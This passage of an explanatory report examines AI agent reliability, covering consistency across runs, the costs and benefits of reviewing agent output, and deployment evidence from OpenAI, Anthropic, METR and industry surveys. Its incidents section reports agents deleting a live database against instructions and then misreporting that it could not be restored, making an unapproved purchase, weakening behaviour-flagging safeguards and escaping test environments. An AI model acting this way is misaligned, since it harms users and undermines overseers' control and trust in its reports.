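Disagreement between runs may also be a sign that an agent is wrong. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks. When a model used its tools in a consistent order, it was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when the order varied. A company could have an agent plan each task twice and send the task to a person if the plans differ. This roughly doubles the cost of planning, and it doesn't catch mistakes that the agent makes every time.

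### Training agents to be consistent

Developers can also train for consistency directly. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning, sampling 16 answers to each mathematics problem during training. Training mainly increased the share of problems on which nearly all 16 answers were correct, and this kind of improvement raises pass^k.

*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains agents to make equivalent choices when the format of their tools changes. The training gives the model the same task with two versions of the tools and penalizes it if its choices differ. A separate part of the training rewards correct tool calls, so the model can't do well just by making the same mistake with both versions.

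Other researchers now judge their methods by consistency. *WRIT* (2026) trains small open models on artificial customer-service conversations and reports pass^4. *TRACE* (2026), which gives an agent a growing collection of reusable skills, reports pass^3 for an in-car assistant with 58 tools and 19 policies. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares repeated runs of each task before and after a change, which can show that an agent became more consistent on some tasks and less on others.

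Most of this work uses small models or narrow tasks, so it doesn't show how much training could improve a frontier agent's consistency. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained for calibration and safety, since both have clearly improved. If so, consistency and discrimination, which have improved little, may also improve once developers train for them.

### Is an agent that succeeds 90% of the time worth using?

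Suppose a successful task is worth $20, each run costs $1, and a failure that nobody catches costs $200. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gives an expected result of

0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $200 − $1 = −$3

The company loses $3 a task on average, even though 90% of runs succeed. It would break even at about 91.4%.

Now suppose a person reviews every result for $5 and catches nine failures in ten. Only 1% of tasks end in an undetected failure, and the expected result is

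0.9 × $20 − 0.01 × $200 − $1 − $5 = $10

This assumes that the reviewer never rejects good work and that catching a failure adds no further cost. But someone may have to redo the failed task, as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes in its model of delegated work. If redoing it costs $30 and the result is still worth $20, the gain falls to $9.10.

Running the agent again on the rejected tasks could lose money. With the same review, another attempt is worth making only if it has at least a 65% chance of success. The rejected tasks are probably harder than average, and if the agent has a 40% chance of success on them, each retry has an expected loss of $10.

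A more thorough review that catches 99% of failures instead of 90% would save another $1.80 a task, so the company shouldn't pay more than $6.80 a task for it.

A more accurate agent may not increase the gain if its mistakes are harder to spot. If the success rate rises to 95% but the reviewer catches only 70% of the remaining failures, the gain is still $10.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how much a failure costs. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calculates that, in this example, review pays for itself if an undetected failure costs more than about $56. Above $1,200, the agent loses money even with review, so the company shouldn't use it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for agents deciding whether to trust stored information. An imperfect check is worthwhile only when the stakes are neither too low nor too high, while a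 perfect check that is cheap enough remains worthwhile however high the stakes get.

### Reviewing only the doubtful results

The review costs five times as much as the run, so an agent that knows which of its results are doubtful can save a lot of money. Suppose the company reviews only a fifth of the results, which lowers the average cost of review to $1 a task:

| Results reviewed | Share of failures among them | Average gain per task |
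|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −$3.00 |
| A random fifth | 20% | −$0.40 |
| The fifth the agent is least sure of | 50% | $5.00 |
| The fifth the agent is least sure of | 90% | $12.20 |
| All | 100% | $10.00 |

The agent has the same 90% success rate in every row, so the difference between rows comes from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Reviewing a fifth of the results is better than reviewing all of them only if that fifth contains at least 78% of the failures.

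Calibration helps the company decide which results it can leave unreviewed. Spending $5 to review a result is worthwhile if the result has more than about a 2.8% chance of being wrong. The company could therefore skip reviewing the results the agent is surest of only if the agent were right on more than 97% of them.

The company should also compare the agent with a person. Someone who did the task perfectly for $8 would net $12 a task, more than the agent earns with a full review and slightly less than it earns with the best selective review.

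As agents get cheaper, review makes up more of the total cost. In the example, the company spends $6 on each task, and a free run would save only $1 of that. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation is getting cheaper while expert checking is not, which encourages companies to use agents without checking their work. The incentive is stronger when other people bear part of the harm. If the company pays only $50 of the $200 that each failure costs, it earns $12 a task without review and $11.50 with it, even though each unreviewed task loses $3 when everyone's costs are counted.

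## Does reported progress show up in deployed use?

Progress shows up clearly in the little data that companies publish on how often their own agents succeed. It is much harder to find in measurements of productivity and profit, and people still supervise most agents closely.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI tracks how often agents finish the work that its researchers give them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates from the company's November report:

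| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended at least as much on the type of work as on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

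These tasks had no answer key. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explained that an AI agent had classified the outcomes and that the success rates excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison used an updated method, so some details may have changed. Excluding uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. For example, if 30 of 100 outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded on 46% of the other 70 tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

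The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of these tasks to half, the average success rate rises from 36% to 52%, even though the agents haven't improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would hide real progress.

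Counting only unaided successes leaves out much of what researchers get from agents. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. A task that needs one correction may still save most of a day for a researcher at their desk, but it is a failure for a company that wants to leave an agent alone overnight.

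These figures can also be roughly compared with METR's time horizons. A logistic curve through the two October figures, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about five times as long. But METR bases its task lengths on how long newcomers take, which can be many times as long as people who know the code would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, that difference alone could explain the gap.

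The same calculation gives about 50 minutes for March, so the horizon on OpenAI's tasks would have doubled roughly every five months. METR's horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. This is good evidence that progress isn't confined to benchmarks, but weak evidence that it is slower at work, because each curve has only two points and the mix of tasks changed.

Spending rose much faster than success. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. At $150 an hour, a human engineer would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, and some of the increase came from researchers switching to more expensive ones. We can't calculate a cost per success because the figures don't link spending to outcomes.

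Researchers value the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

Anthropic publishes a different measure, which tracks how much work people delegate to Claude rather than how often the result is good. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

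### What companies let agents do

The most detailed evidence from outside the AI labs is in *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

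Most of these agents had limited autonomy. Of 60 systems, 68% took about ten steps or fewer before a person had to step in, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the developers had also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each part but can't change the plan.

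Tightly limiting an agent's autonomy is a sensible response to errors that accumulate over many steps. Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. Some gave it read-only access, as with an agent that investigates faults and writes a report for an engineer. Others had it work in an isolated copy of the system, where a program checked its changes before they reached the real one.

Human checks were the most common form of evaluation. Among the 31 systems whose developers answered the question about evaluation, 74% used human checks, 52% used a language model as judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own and instead used customer feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Some teams with AI judges sent answers with low confidence scores to experts, along with a random sample of the rest.

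Several teams could not quickly tell when an agent was wrong. The company with the insurance agent might learn of a mistake only when it lost money or a patient's approval was delayed. Switching to a newer model didn't always help, because it could break prompts and tests that a team had built around the old model's behaviour. One team kept running old models for this reason.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to building agents. Their survey supports this only indirectly, because the top priority, chosen by 38% of respondents, was "core technical performance", which combines reliability with robustness and the ability to handle more users. By comparison, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The interviews are better evidence, since many teams said they needed experts to check the agent's work, and several found that errors grew as tasks became more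 complex.

Cost was a smaller worry. The teams that chose the strongest models said running them cost very little compared with the doctors' or senior engineers' time it saved. Some still sent simple subtasks to cheaper models, and one had trained an open model because commercial models were too expensive at its volume of work.

The survey can't show how common any of this is across the economy. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through agent-building events, an online course and their own networks, and deliberately focused on systems that had reached users, so companies that gave up on an agent are missing from the main results. Even if the 31 answers had come from a random sample, the true share relying on human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so the ten-step limit describes practice in 2025.

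### How closely people supervise

Usage records avoid some of these problems because they show what people do rather than what they say they do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) combined records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

The median Claude Code turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

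As users gained experience, they seem to have switched from approving each of the agent's actions to watching for problems. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction.

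Of the tool calls made by other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, like sending an email to a customer.

An irreversible-action rate of 0.8% is less reassuring for a whole task than for a single action. If these actions occurred at random, a task with 50 actions would have a 33% chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain jobs, so many agents would never take one, while an airline's refund agent might take one in most conversations.

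A language model classified each tool call without the rest of the run as context, so it may have missed checks that people made later. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where tests and version histories make mistakes unusually easy to catch and undo.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Like OpenAI's figures, these come from a company assessing its own product on tasks its staff chose. Still, both companies found large improvements within months on work that wasn't selected for a benchmark.

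### Do agents make people faster?

A higher success rate doesn't necessarily save time, since someone has to write the request, wait and check the result. METR has tested this in experiments that randomly assign whether a developer may use AI on each task. In data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

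METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the estimates but warned that they were unreliable:

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

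Both of the later estimates are compatible with no effect. They also probably understate how much AI helps, because the developers who gained most from it were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

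This kind of selection can hide most of a real effect. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer withholds from the trial four in five of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving is only 8%.

Time is also hard to measure when developers run several agents at once. A developer who runs three agents for an hour on three tasks may record an hour for each, although each took only 20 minutes of attention. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to put up with working by hand.

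*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data to look for signs of this selection. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's explanation, since these are the tasks developers were most likely to hold back. But the reanalysis can't measure the speedup on tasks that developers didn't submit.

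Based on conversations with developers, METR thinks AI was probably speeding them up by early 2026, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. Its first trial showed that developers' estimates of their own speed can be quite wrong, so there is reason for caution about the enthusiasm in OpenAI's survey. In July 2026, METR still considered such experiments very difficult to run accurately.

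Output is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, under every economic model he tried. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The assumption about quality matters a lot because agents often write working code that maintainers wouldn't accept. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

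### Adoption and profit

Business surveys cover far more companies, but they measure AI use and profit, which are less direct evidence of reliability. In December 2026, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that hadn't grown.

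The adoption figure counts companies rather than tasks, so a law firm where one employee uses a chatbot to draft emails may count the same as one that has agents reviewing every contract. Most uses of AI don't involve agents. A company can also adopt an agent that often fails, if the failures do little harm, or reject a reliable one because it doesn't work with the company's old software.

Profit depends on even more factors. Suppose an agent does a job perfectly at half the previous cost, but the job makes up only 1% of the company's expenses. Total expenses fall by 0.5%, which an executive might not notice or might credit to something else. Another company could profit from an agent that fails 40% of the time if automated tests catch the failures. Competition can also force a company to pass the savings on to customers, leaving its profits unchanged.

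The unchanged 37% figure is therefore poor evidence that agents have stopped getting more reliable, but somewhat better evidence against claims that rising benchmark scores have already transformed most companies' finances.

### What incidents can show

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. He had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote, incorrectly, that the data couldn't be restored. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

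In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him first. OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's approval before buying anything.

In a more recent case inside OpenAI, two of the company's own coding agents weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes, which cites an OpenAI incident report from October 2026.

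Cases like these are useful for finding weak points. Lemkin's instruction not to change anything was only text in the agent's prompt, which the agent could ignore. Denying the agent permission to delete live data would have prevented the deletion however the model behaved.

But we can't tell from incidents alone how often agents fail, because a failure rate also requires the number of uses. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes. Eighty incidents in 10,000 test runs would be a rate of 0.8%, while 80 in 100 million would be less than one in a million. Regulators can calculate accidents per million flights because airlines count their flights, but companies seldom publish how many runs their agents make.

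The count of incidents is also incomplete, because people notice a deleted database but may never notice a slightly wrong refund. Incidents can become more common even as agents become safer, if agents are used more. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI now run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. If the failure rate per hour had halved over the same period, the number of failures per researcher would still have risen more than fivefold.

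### Why use might lag behind scores

Unreliability is the best-supported explanation for the close supervision. The teams in Pan and colleagues' study deliberately limited their agents' steps to keep them reliable, and OpenAI's researchers still had to intervene to prevent many of the longer tasks from failing. A company whose experts check every result also saves much less than expected from the agent's speed. However, neither source shows how much supervision the agents of late 2026 would need in an ordinary company.

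Anthropic puts more weight on slow adoption. It argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, based partly on evidence that the longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model. That inference is reasonable, but growth would also be steady if users were gradually learning which tasks they could safely delegate. The behavior of experienced users supports both explanations. They let more actions run without prior approval, which suggests that some of their early caution was unnecessary, but they also interrupt more often, which suggests that the agent still goes wrong fairly often.

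Slow adoption explains the profit figures better than it explains the supervision. Fitting an agent into old software, security rules and existing jobs takes time, even if the agent works well. Software developers, who face fewer of these obstacles, have adopted agents much faster. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users now average 20 hours a week with it.

Selective reporting probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents, choose which results to publish and define success themselves. Companies with disappointing results have little reason to publish any, and surveys of deployed systems mostly miss failed projects. Still, OpenAI's report is more than advertising, because it includes a 25% success rate on serving code and its researchers' complaints.

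Benchmarks can also understate what agents do in practice. At work, people choose suitable tasks, answer the agent's questions and clear obstacles such as a missing password, much as the CRUX researchers did in their app trial. An agent that fails a benchmark task on its own might finish the same task at work after one correction. This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks without help.

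A company could find out which explanation applies to it by setting aside a random sample of its own tasks and giving the same sample to each new agent. It would record how often the agent succeeds alone, how often it succeeds with help, and how many minutes of human attention each task takes. If unaided success rises but review time doesn't fall, the company is probably supervising out of habit. If success on the company's tasks stays flat while benchmark scores rise, the benchmarks are measuring something the company doesn't need.
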